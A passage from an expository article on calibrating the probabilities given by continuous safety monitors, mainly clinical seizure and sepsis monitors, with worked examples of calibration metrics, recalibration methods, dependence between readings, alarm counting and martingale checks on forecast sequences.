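# Calibration of moment-by-moment probabilities in continuous safety monitoring

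## What a probability at every moment claims, and what calibration means

Continuous safety monitoring means watching a stream of data, automatically and without pause, for signs of danger. In a hospital, the stream may be a brain recording, or the vital signs and laboratory results added to a patient's chart. In an online service, it may be the text that a language model is writing. Many of these monitors contain a sequence classifier, a program that reads a sequence piece by piece and gives a number between 0 and 1 after each piece. That number is a moment-by-moment probability that what the monitor warns of is true at that step, given only the data received so far. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often the warned-of condition is actually true. If a calibrated monitor shows 30% at ten thousand moments, the condition is true at about three thousand of them.

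People and software act on these readings. A nurse walks to a bedside, or a program cuts off a reply. Whether the response makes sense depends on how probable the danger is, so a monitor can rank every moment correctly from safest to most dangerous and still mislead the people watching it, for example by reporting 30% when the probability is 5%.

### The question behind the number

To check a probability, we need to know what event it refers to. Some monitors have a present-state target, meaning they estimate the probability that an event is happening now. For example, the seizure detectors in *Calibration Methods for Automatic Seizure Detection Algorithms* (Borovac, Agustsson and colleagues) cut an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) into 16-second segments and give each segment a value that can be read as the probability that it contains a seizure.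 Other monitors have a horizon target, meaning they estimate at every step the probability that an event will begin within the next h minutes or hours. For example, a monitor might repeatedly estimate the chance that a patient's blood pressure will drop below a set level in the next ten minutes. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for clinical models in general, calling models of current events diagnostic and models of future events prognostic.

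Y_t is 1 if the true answer at step t is yes and 0 if it is no. Under a present-state target, Y_t is 1 from the start of the seizure to its end. Under a horizon target, Y_t is 1 during the h minutes before the start. Whoever evaluates the monitor then has to decide how to handle the steps during the seizure, when asking whether it will begin no longer makes much sense.

The choice of question can greatly change the base rate, which is the share of moments at which the answer is yes. If a patient is recorded for 24 hours and has one two-minute seizure, the answer to "Is it happening now?" is yes for 120 of 86,400 seconds, or 0.14% of the time. The answer to "Will it begin within an hour?" is yes for 3,600 seconds, or 4.2% of the time. A reading of 5% is therefore thirty-six times the base rate for the first question but only slightly above it for the second.

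### Calibration and discrimination

Let p_t be the monitor's output at step t. The monitor is calibrated if

P(Y_t = 1 | p_t = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

In words, the definition requires the event to be present (or about to begin) at a fraction p of all the moments when the reading is p. The condition applies to those moments collectively, so it can hold even when the readings are wrong for particular groups. Suppose readings of 10% come equally often from two wards, and the event follows 5% of them in one ward and 15% in the other. The monitor satisfies the definition at 10% but is wrong in both wards. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, rank four grades of calibration. The weakest requires only that the average prediction match the overall event rate. The strongest, which they call utopian, requires a correct probability for every combination of patient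 characteristics. The definition above is their "moderate" grade, one step below the strongest, and is the sense most of the literature uses.

Discrimination, unlike calibration, is how well a model ranks positive moments above negative ones, regardless of the exact probabilities it assigns. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive moment gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

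A model can separate positive from negative moments perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose 10 of 100 moments are positive, and a model gives 4% to each positive moment and 2% to each of the rest. Its AUROC is 1 because every positive moment ranks above every negative one. But the event is present every time the model gives 4%, and someone who responds only at 5% or above will never respond. Conversely, a model that gives 10% at all 100 moments is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone tell positive moments from negative ones.

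Milder versions of this occur in practice. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, using data on two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.771. The NICE Framingham model had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing a model by AUROC alone would therefore have meant selecting nearly twice as many men for treatment.

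### Measuring the gap

The measures are easiest to follow with a numerical example. Suppose a monitor only ever shows five values, and someone has collected 1,000 of its readings and checked what was true at each. These invented figures treat the readings as independent, although neighbouring readings in a real stream are not.

| Reading | Number of readings | Events | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
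| 10% | 600 | 12 | 2% | 8 points |
| 30% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 20 points |
| 50% | 100 | 25 | 25% | 25 points |
| 70% | 60 | 27 | 45% | 25 points |
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 20 points |
| All | 1,000 | 112 | 11.2% | |

The ranking is decent, since the observed frequency rises with the reading and the AUROC is 0.86. But every reading is higher than the corresponding observed frequency.

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against stated probability. A calibrated model follows the diagonal. Points below it, like all five here, mean that the readings are too high, and points above it mean that they are too low. A real monitor puts out a continuum of values, so drawing the diagram requires grouping them into bins or fitting a smooth curve. The plot does not show how many readings are behind each point, which matters when one point rests on 600 and another on 40. Partly for that reason,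 *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide covering 32 measures, lists a plot of how the probabilities are distributed in each outcome group as essential, along with a calibration plot, AUROC and a measure of clinical usefulness.

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap over bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. With n_k readings in bin k, average reading p_k and observed frequency o_k,

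ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |o_k − p_k|.

For the table this is 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.06 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.136, so the monitor is off by 13.6 percentage points on average. The 90% readings, which are the most likely to send someone to a bedside, contribute only 0.8 of those points because there are only 40 of them. When events are rare, ECE mostly measures calibration during quiet stretches.

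It has other weaknesses. The result depends on how many bins the analyst uses and where their edges lie. A model that always shows the base rate scores a perfect zero, though it is useless. The common version of the formula, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularised in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, can also hide miscalibration. It bins the model's confidence in whichever answer it favours and compares that with accuracy. For a two-way question, a reading of 10% then counts as 90% confidence in "no event" and lands in the same bin as a reading of 90%. In the table, that joint bin is right 616 times out of 640, or 96%, so the model looks slightly underconfident even though readings of 90% come true only 70% of the time. Borovac and colleagues, whose recordings contain seizures less than 10% of the time, also computed the error separately for seizure and non-seizure segments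 and gave the two equal weight.

The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p_t − Y_t)².

Lower is better, and for the table it is 0.0952. By itself that figure is hard to read, because the score mixes calibration with discrimination. When all readings in a bin are equal, it splits exactly into three terms, with ō for the base rate:

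Brier = Σ (n_k / n)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / n)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

Statisticians call the terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the miscalibration, here 0.0234. Resolution measures how far the bins' event rates spread out from the base rate, here 0.0277, and a higher value improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is, here 0.112 × 0.888 = 0.0995, so no model can change it. A monitor that showed 11.2% at every moment would score 0.0995. The one in the table does only slightly better, because miscalibration cancels most of the benefit of its ability to rank. Replacing each reading with its bin's observed frequency would lower the score to 0.0718.

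The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores for rare events look good. If an event is present at 1% of moments, a constant forecast of 1% scores about 0.01. *A local outpatient practice-level prediction model for short-term psychiatric emergency presentation* reports a Brier score of 0.017 for a model with a calibration slope of 1.36 and an intercept of 1.08, where the targets are 1 and 0.

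Log loss is the other score that needs no bins:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [Y_t ln p_t + (1 − Y_t) ln(1 − p_t)].

Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If the event is present, the penalty is 0.69 for a reading of 50%, 4.6 for a reading of 1%, and infinite for a reading of exactly zero. The log loss for the table is 0.327, or 0.246 when the observed frequencies replace the readings. Most neural networks are trained to minimise log loss.

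The calibration intercept and slope describe the kind of error as well as its size. To find the slope, the analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the logit of the reading, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. The slope should be 1. A lower slope means that the readings are too extreme, and a higher one that they are not extreme enough. The analyst then fixes the slope at 1 and estimates the intercept, which should be 0; a negative value means overestimation. The table gives a slope of 1.12 and an intercept of −1.30, so the spread is nearly right, but the true odds are lower than the stated odds by a factor of about 3.7 throughout. Van Calster and colleagues describe a coronary artery disease model from 18 European and American centres whose readings were too high overall and too extreme when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept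 was −1.04 and the slope 0.63. They also warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee a curve near the diagonal, and they suggest having at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without before trusting the curve.

### When to act on a reading

A monitor that ranks patients correctly is enough for deciding which patient to look at first. Calibration matters when people also use the monitor to decide whether to respond at all.

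Let c be the cost of a needless response, and b the benefit of a needed one, net of whatever the response itself costs. If the probability that the response is needed is p, then responding brings p × b − (1 − p) × c on average, and doing nothing brings zero. Responding is better when

p × b > (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to p > c / (c + b).

With c = 1 and b = 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Twenty moments at exactly 5% would contain, on average, one needed response, which gains 19, and nineteen needless ones, which lose 1 each, so the gains and losses balance.

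The medical literature describes the same rule in several ways. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* takes a missed cancer to be four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, which gives a threshold of 1/(4 + 1) = 20%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, instead infer the ratio from the threshold. A doctor who would do a prostate biopsy at a 10% risk of high-grade cancer, odds of 1 to 9, is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, do the same for an American guideline that recommends statins above a 7.5% ten-year risk. That threshold implies that the benefit to someone who would otherwise have the event is about twelve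 times the harm to someone who would not.

The rule assumes that p is a true probability. Vickers and colleagues illustrate what happens when it isn't. Dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy.

The monitor in the table errs in the other direction. Its lowest reading is 10%, so with a threshold of 5% staff respond at all 1,000 moments. The 112 needed responses add 112 × 19 = 2,128 and the 888 needless ones subtract 888, for a net benefit of 1,240. But the 600 moments with the lowest reading have a true event rate of 2%, below the threshold, so staff should not respond to them. Responding only at the other 400 gives a net benefit of 100 × 19 − 300 = 1,600. This policy misses twelve real events but is still better if 19 is the right value for b. Someone who finds twelve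 missed events intolerable has a b higher than 19, and should lower the threshold openly rather than rely on the monitor's inflated readings to trigger the extra responses.

Miscalibration has the same effect as changing c and b without the user's knowledge. Someone who responds at 10% has decided that one needed response is worth nine needless ones. On this monitor, the true probability is 2% when the reading is 10%, and responding at 2% makes sense only if one needed response is worth at least forty-nine needless ones.

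*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces this to a check of two event rates. Using a model at threshold t has a higher net benefit than never responding exactly when the event rate among flagged cases is above t, and a higher net benefit than always responding exactly when the event rate among unflagged cases is below t. Net benefit is the share of true positives minus the share of false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t). Overestimation tends to break the first condition by adding lower-risk cases to the flagged group, and underestimation tends to break the second. The monitor in the table flags everything at 5%, so it is identical to always responding.

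An alarm can also be corrected by leaving the numbers alone and moving the cut-off. In the table, a cut-off of 20% on the raw reading would pick out just the right 400 moments. This works because, as Mishra and colleagues prove, among all versions of a score that keep its ranking, the one calibrated at a given threshold has the greatest net benefit there. Moving the cut-off calibrates the monitor at a single point, which is enough if the monitor triggers one kind of response at one fixed threshold. It is not enough when the number itself is on a screen, since one person may want to look in on the patient at 5% and another to start a drug at 40%, and each needs the reading to be right at their own threshold. By the same reasoning, an error far from any threshold does no harm, so someone who responds at 5% loses nothing if the 90% readings should be 70%.

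The rule also has limits, which are more serious in continuous monitoring. It covers one decision at one moment, but a monitor may raise the same alarm forty times for the same seizure, and the fortieth response is worth much less than the first. The rule also requires p to be the probability that the event will happen if nobody responds. Mishra and colleagues include this condition in their definition and assume that data on outcomes without the intervention are available, but a monitor in use does not provide such data if its alarms lead to treatment.

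### Recalibration

Recalibration uses held-out data to fit a correction that turns a model's raw outputs into better probabilities, without changing the model itself. All four standard methods learn a map from raw output to corrected probability, but they differ in the shapes they allow for that map.

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with two parameters. It takes the logit z and outputs

q = σ(αz + β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

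choosing α and β to minimise log loss on the held-out data. α stretches or squeezes the readings and β shifts them all up or down. Medical statisticians have the same procedure, which Mishra and colleagues trace to David Cox in 1958, under the name of logistic recalibration. On the 1,000 readings in the table the best fit is α = 1.12 and β = −1.26, and it turns the five readings into 2.4%, 9.9%, 22%, 42% and 77%. (A proper test would use fresh readings.) The lowest group now falls below a 5% threshold, as it should.

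Temperature scaling has only one parameter, a positive number T, and outputs q = σ(z/T). A T above 1 pulls readings toward 50%, and a T below 1 pushes them toward 0% or 100%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that, for a yes-or-no question, this is Platt scaling without the shift. The missing shift matters a good deal for monitors because a reading of 50% stays at 50% whatever T is, and in the table it should be 25%. Lowering T would improve the 10% and 30% readings but worsen the 70% and 90% ones.

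Such shifts are common with rare events because developers often train a model on extra copies of the rare cases to give it enough examples, and the model then learns an inflated base rate. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, on coronary aneurysms in Kawasaki disease, shows how large the effect can be. After oversampling, only about one event occurred for every eighteen the model predicted, and the Brier score was 0.201. The slope was fine, at 0.94. Correcting the intercept alone made the predicted and observed totals match and cut the Brier score to 0.022. High predictions were still too high, which a single shift could not correct.

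Histogram binning sorts the held-out readings into bins and replaces each reading with the observed frequency in its bin, without fitting a curve. The table's monitor would then show 2%, 10%, 25%, 45% and 70%. This method can fit any shape of error, but every reading in a bin gets the same number, so any ranking within the bin is lost.

Isotonic regression chooses the bins and their values together, minimising squared error under the condition that a higher reading never maps to a lower probability. If one group of readings had an observed frequency of 25% and the next higher group, of equal size, had 20%, it would merge them and give both 22.5%. For the data in the table, it would give the same result as histogram binning, because the frequencies already rise with the readings.

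None of these corrections can make a model better at telling positive moments from negative ones. A strictly increasing map leaves the ranking unchanged, and a map with flat steps can only lose some of it. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares methods by how much each one improves the Brier score. Since a correction cannot add resolution, any improvement must come from better calibration, and any lost ranking counts against the method. Across nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, smooth maps beat binning methods, which did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. For yes-or-no questions, the three best methods on average were all logistic curves, including Platt scaling on the logits. No method consistently improved classical models for tabular data, while nearly any correction helped image networks. None of the data were streams, but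 the advantage of a smooth map with few parameters probably carries over to a monitor that has seen few separate events, since a flexible map would have even less to learn from.

Applying one correction to a whole stream may still be too crude. Leathart and Polaczuk (2020), in *Temporal Probability Calibration*, found that the calibration error of text classifiers changes as more of the text arrives.

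### Why neural networks drift from their own probabilities

In theory, training with log loss should produce calibrated probabilities, because predicting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this guarantee holds only with infinite data.

Guo and colleagues described in 2017 how large neural networks become overconfident. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by growing more confident, and its confidence then exceeds its accuracy on new data. In one of their runs, on a collection of small images in 100 classes, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% late in training, but the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss. They found more miscalibration in deeper and wider networks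 and in those trained with batch normalisation (a way of rescaling signals inside the network) or with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim to have shown causes. A 110-layer network on the same images had an ECE of 16.5%, which temperature scaling cut to 1.3%.

It is no longer generally true that modern networks are overconfident, which was the standard view for some years. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models and found that the newest families were among the best calibrated and that the amount of pretraining data made no consistent difference. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that a still newer generation is underconfident. ConvNeXt, with 86.2% accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection, had an ECE of 0.094 because it was underconfident, compared with 0.038 for an older, less accurate model. On biomedical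 images, convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whatever their generation. Because a network's age or size is a poor guide to whether it is over- or underconfident, someone has to measure this on the data at hand.

Hekler and colleagues also tested whether a correction still works when the data change after it is fitted. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 on ordinary photographs. With another model, EVA, it raised ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two worst levels of image corruption.

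## A constructed example: checking one monitor's stream of probabilities

This example uses a hypothetical seizure monitor. It reads the EEGs of 50 patients for 20 hours each, and once a second it gives the probability that the patient is having a seizure at that second. This produces 72,000 readings per patient and 3.6 million in all. Patients are in seizure for 1% of the seconds, an average of twelve minutes each. Because every figure is made up, we know the true answer at each stage and can see which checks find it.

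### Undoing the training mix

Seizures are so rare that the developers trained the monitor on equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure seconds. On the ward, it reads 90%. How likely is it that the patient is having a seizure?

Let x be the EEG data so far and π the base rate. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

P(seizure | x) / P(no seizure | x) = [P(x | seizure) / P(x | no seizure)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first factor on the right is how much more typical x is of a seizure than of normal activity. Picking more or fewer seizure seconds for training does not alter it. Only the second factor changes, from 1 in training (50 to 50) to 1/99 on the ward (1 to 99). So

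odds on the ward = odds in training × (1/99) / 1.

A reading of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. Dividing by 99 gives odds of 1 to 11, or a probability of 1/12 (about 8%). A nurse who takes the 90% at face value will therefore be right one time in twelve.

The odds for every other reading shrink by the same factor. A reading of 50% becomes 1%, a reading of 99% becomes 50%, and it takes a reading of 99.9% to justify a belief of about 90%. On the logit scale, the correction subtracts ln 99, or about 4.6, from every reading. This is Platt scaling with α = 1 and β = −4.6, and it needs no held-out data.

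*Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) uses a version of this formula for decision trees and credits Charles Elkan with an equivalent method and a formal derivation in 2001. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that the same problem arises when researchers develop a test on a case-control cohort, which has a much higher proportion of sick people than the population, and that they can fix it without retraining.

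Weighting the training examples has the same effect as changing the mix. If the log loss counts each seizure second w times as much as any other second, it is lowest when the model's odds are w times the true odds. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained an hourly sepsis model this way in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, with weights based on the inverse of how common the positive hours were. Anyone who wants calibrated probabilities from such a model has to divide its odds by the weight.

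The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the base rate. If 2% of seconds on the ward are seizure seconds, a raw probability of 90% is corrected to 15%. If the base rate is 0.1%, as it might be among patients monitored only as a precaution, the same 90% is corrected to 0.9%.

The formula also fails when rebalancing changes what the examples look like. Random undersampling, which discards some of the common class, leaves the likelihood in Bayes' rule unchanged. SMOTE, which creates new rare cases by interpolating between real ones, changes it. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) applied the formula to a model trained with SMOTE, and the ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Only isotonic regression repaired the calibration. Platt scaling is not a safe default after undersampling either. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*,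 conclude that it may be appropriate if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data. Undersampling shifts the logit by a constant, which a logistic curve can correct, but the model may have other errors that no logistic curve fits.

### Errors that quiet hours hide

Suppose the developers retrain the monitor on recordings in their natural proportions, so the correction is no longer needed. To keep the arithmetic short, let the new version show only two values.

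| Reading | Seconds | Seconds in seizure | Observed frequency | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,528,000 | 14,112 | 0.4% | 0.006 |
| 90% | 72,000 | 21,600 | 30% | 0.012 |
| All | 3,600,000 | 35,712 | 1.0% | 0.018 |

The monitor's high readings, the only ones anyone would act on, are three times too high. Its ECE is still only 0.018, because it is off by less than two percentage points on average.

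A harmless monitor could have the same ECE. Suppose a monitor is exactly right at its high readings but shows 2.2% instead of 0.4% in the quiet seconds. Its ECE is also 0.018, but its errors would change treatment only if the threshold for acting lay between 0.4% and 2.2%. The errors of the monitor in the table matter for any threshold between 30% and 90%. If a doctor gives a sedating drug whenever that monitor reads 50% or more, seven times in ten the patient is not having a seizure.

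*TCE* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which most predictions fall into a single bin and ECE does little more than compare the average prediction with the average outcome. On one of its test datasets, several models had small ECEs, but none were well calibrated according to a measure that tests each bin statistically.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) describe the problem in intensive care. Their models identify 25 conditions from patients' charts and chest X-rays. The main model had an overall ECE of 2.1 percentage points but was severely miscalibrated for individual conditions, especially rare ones. They also tested a safeguard in which the model refers its most uncertain cases to a doctor. Giving rare conditions more weight in training more than doubled the ECE but raised the AUROC on the cases the model kept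 from 0.705 to 0.764, averaged over conditions and referral rates.

The figures that Lechuga López and colleagues report for each condition need careful reading, because they group cases by the true answer. When a perfectly calibrated monitor reads 30%, the patient is in seizure 30% of the time. If those seconds are grouped by whether the patient was actually in seizure, the observed frequency is 100% in one group and zero in the other. Grouping this way makes every imperfect monitor look miscalibrated, so some of the error they found for rare conditions would appear in a calibrated model too. It is safer to group by what staff know at the time, such as the reading, the patient and the hour.

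A better summary number may not remove the need for this. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE treats a five-point gap at 55% confidence like a five-point gap at 95%, although the second is a much worse failure. They prove that ECE can be almost zero while overconfidence, by their measure, is as large as you like. Their alternative, the calibrated size ratio, gives each wrong prediction a score of 1/(1 − confidence) and each right one zero, then averages the scores. A calibrated model scores about 1, and an overconfident one scores more. In the table's monitor, the quiet readings amount to 99% confidence in "no seizure" and are wrong 0.4% of the time instead of 1%, so they average 0.4. The high readings are wrong 70% of the time instead of 10%, so they average 7. The whole stream scores 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 7 = 0.53, which suggests that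 the monitor is underconfident. The quiet readings outweigh the high ones in this measure too, so we see the score of 7 only if we compute it for the high readings alone.

The high readings can also mix different kinds of patients, as the 10% readings mixed two different wards in the earlier example. Suppose each patient contributes 1,440 high readings. In 30 patients, half of these are right. In the other 20, who never have a seizure, none are right because the monitor mistakes chewing for a seizure. Mapping 90% to the overall 30% would fix the reliability diagram, but 30% would still be wrong for every patient, because the correct figure is 50% in the first group and 0% in the second.

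Time since the start of the recording can matter in the same way. If a third of the high readings come in the first hour, while the electrodes settle, and only 5% of those are right, the later ones are right 42.5% of the time. Correcting all the high readings to 30% would make the first hour's readings six times too high and the later ones too low.

### What 3.6 million predictions are worth

The 3.6 million predictions are not independent. Two seconds from the same patient resemble each other, because the patient, the electrodes and often the seizure are the same. The 95% confidence interval for the 1% base rate is therefore wider than the 0.99% to 1.01% that independent predictions would give.

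Suppose there are K patients with m readings each, every outcome has variance σ², and any two outcomes from the same patient have correlation ρ. The sum of one patient's outcomes then has a variance made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Working this through for the average over all K × m readings gives

variance of the average = [σ² / (K × m)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The last bracket is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance. With m = 72,000, even a correlation as small as 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 71,999 × 0.05, or about 3,600, so the 3.6 million predictions carry as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. The interval for the base rate is then about 0.4% to 1.6%, sixty times wider than before.

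When m is large, the effective number of predictions is close to K/ρ, here 50/0.05 = 1,000, which does not depend on m. Keeping one reading in ten would lose almost no information, and recording each patient for 40 hours instead of 20 would add almost none unless readings from the extra hours were less correlated with the earlier ones. Doubling the number of patients would double the information.

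The frequency for the high readings is estimated less precisely than the base rate, because patients differ more in how often those readings are right. The high readings are right 50% of the time in 30 patients and never in 20, so the correlation between readings from the same patient is 0.29, and the 72,000 readings carry about as much information as 175 independent ones. The observed frequency of 30% therefore has an interval of roughly 23% to 37%. Assuming independence would have given 29.7% to 30.3%.

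This kind of mistake is easy to make. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, fitted a model that predicts the winner of a basketball game, using scores taken every 15 seconds in 3,461 games. They warn that the model's standard errors are too small because the fit treats all scores as independent, even those from the same game. The statistical tests built into some calibration measures have the same weakness when applied to a stream. Suppose the quiet readings were 0.40% and the observed frequency was 0.42%. A test that treated the 3.5 million seconds as independent would put that gap at six standard errors and reject calibration, even though the difference is too small to matter in practice.

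The formula assumes that every pair of seconds is equally correlated. In a real recording, neighbouring seconds are nearly identical and seconds ten hours apart much less so, and patients have recordings of different lengths. Resampling by patient avoids having to model any of this:

1. Draw 50 patients at random from the 50, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and about a third not at all.
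2. Take each drawn patient's whole recording, and recompute the frequency, the ECE or the entire reliability diagram.
3. Repeat a thousand times or so, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

Because each recording is resampled whole, the interval reflects the dependence within it. If only six patients ever have a seizure, however, all thousand repetitions draw on the same six, and the interval is likely to be too narrow. Each patient's data should also stay together in recalibration, so that no patient is used both to fit the correction and to test it.

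Patients are also grouped by hospital. *Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) offers three ways to draw a calibration curve from several hospitals' data, along with a curve for each hospital and prediction intervals that show how much hospitals vary. A hospital considering buying the monitor should look at the prediction interval, because it shows how wrong the readings might be there, and the average over other hospitals may be a poor guide.

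### Readings and alarms

Suppose the monitor does much better on a new patient. She has ten one-minute seizures, and the monitor reads 90% throughout each. It also rises to 90% twenty times when she is not having a seizure, for three seconds each time. That makes 600 high readings during seizures and 60 outside them, so the pooled frequency is 600/660, or 91%. This is close to the 90% reading, so the patient falls almost exactly on the diagonal of a reliability diagram.

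The nurse experiences thirty alarms, of which ten are real. The per-alarm frequency is 33%.

Both figures are correct. They differ because a long alarm counts sixty times in the pooled frequency and once in the per-alarm frequency. The pooled frequency is the chance that a randomly chosen high second is a seizure second. The per-alarm frequency is the chance that a seizure is under way when the alarm goes off. Walking to the bedside is a response to an alarm, so the rule for when to act should use the per-alarm frequency.

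Grouping the high readings by how long each alarm has lasted explains the gap. In the first three seconds of an alarm, 30 readings are right and 60 are wrong, so the probability of a seizure is 33%. From the fourth second on, every reading is right. The monitor shows 90% throughout, which is too high for the first three seconds and too low for the next 57, and the two errors average out. A monitor that used everything it had received, including the length of the current run, would show 33% for three seconds and then jump to nearly 100%.

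If the alarm sounded only after four high readings in a row, this patient would have no false alarms, and the true alarms would come three seconds later. In practice, false alarms vary in length, so a longer delay removes more of them but leaves less warning time.

The pooled frequency can also be lower than the fraction of alarms that are right. If a loose electrode caused one ten-minute false alarm, and there were no other false alarms, the pooled frequency would be 600/1,200, or 50%, while ten of the eleven alarms would be right.

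The per-alarm frequency depends on what counts as one alarm. Suppose the twenty flickers come in four bursts, each lasting less than a minute. Merging high readings less than a minute apart would leave four false alarms and ten true ones, raising the frequency from 33% to 71% without any change in the monitor. A per-alarm figure therefore means little unless the merging rule is stated. This applies to any monitor that updates faster than people can respond, including the Hypotension Prediction Index, which anaesthetists use to anticipate low blood pressure in surgery.

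### How a forecast of one event should move

So far we have compared readings with outcomes. When a monitor forecasts one fixed event, we can also check how its probability changes from one moment to the next.

Suppose the ward has a second invented program. Throughout the 20 hours, it gives the probability that the patient will go into status epilepticus, a seizure that does not stop by itself, before the recording ends. It starts at 5% for everyone. The question never changes, and the program only learns more about the answer. Let F_t be everything known at time t, and p_t = P(Y = 1 | F_t) the correct probability given that knowledge. Then

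E[p_{t+1} | F_t] = p_t.

The average of the possible next values, weighted by their probabilities, is the current value. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The property holds because if the present data implied that the forecast would average 8% an hour from now, they would already justify a forecast of 8%. For example, a patient at 5% might go to 15% with probability one quarter or to 1.7% with probability three quarters, which gives an average of about 5%.

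This is a stronger requirement than calibration at each moment. Suppose that after one hour the program correctly puts a sixth of the patients at 20% and the rest at 2%, and after two hours it puts everybody back at 5%. A reliability diagram for either hour would be perfect. But a patient at 20% is certain to fall to 5%, and a good forecast would not change in a way that is known in advance. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, therefore define a sequence of forecasts of one event as calibrated when each forecast is correct given all the forecasts up to that point. They prove that this is equivalent to the forecasts, followed by the outcome, forming a martingale.

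The martingale property limits how often a forecast can reach a high value. Suppose 1,000 patients all start at 5%, so about 50 will have the event. If the forecasts are calibrated, at least half of the patients whose forecast reaches 50% will have the event after it first does so. Since only about 50 patients have the event, at most about 100, or 10% of the total, can reach 50%. In general, a calibrated forecast that starts at p₀ reaches x with probability at most p₀/x. If many more than 10% of the patients reach 50%, the program is overreacting, and we can tell this without knowing any patient's outcome.

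Some of those who reach 50% will be fine. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *Extreme-Path Benchmarks for Sequential Probability Forecasts*, work out how many to expect. Among paths on which the event never happens, the share that reach x is at most

[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] × [(1 − x) / x].

For p₀ = 5% and x = 50%, the limit is 5.3%, or 50 of the 950 patients who stay well. The share equals this limit when the forecast moves smoothly, and jumps only lower it. In up to one game in nine between two teams, the eventual loser should at some point have had a 90% chance of winning, provided neither team started above 90%. One case where a forecast reached 90% and the event did not happen is therefore weak evidence against the forecast.

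They compared this benchmark with the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN published from 2018 to 2024. In 1,832 American football games, the losing teams' peak win probabilities were about as high as they should have been. In 8,261 basketball games, high peaks were too common, and those that should have occurred in 5% of games occurred in 7%. Overreaction to the score could explain this, but so could rounding or delays in the published figures.

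A patient's highest forecast can be identified only afterwards, and checking it as if it were an ordinary forecast gives absurd results. In the group of 1,000, the forecast for each of the 50 patients who have the event ends at 100%, because by then the outcome is known. So every patient whose forecast peaked at 50%, 70% or 90% stayed well, and the observed frequency of the event at each of those peaks is zero. The first time a forecast reaches 50% can be checked, because staff can recognise that moment as it happens. Length of stay also distorts peaks, since a longer stay gives more chances for a high value, as Do and colleagues note of sepsis scores.

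### Testing for too much movement

The expected total movement can also be calculated. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty as p(1 − p). They prove that, for correct forecasts, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the event is settled by the end, no uncertainty remains, so the expected movement over the whole path equals the initial uncertainty, p₀(1 − p₀).

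For example, the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, and the movement is 0.25² = 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 100% or zero, and the movement is 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

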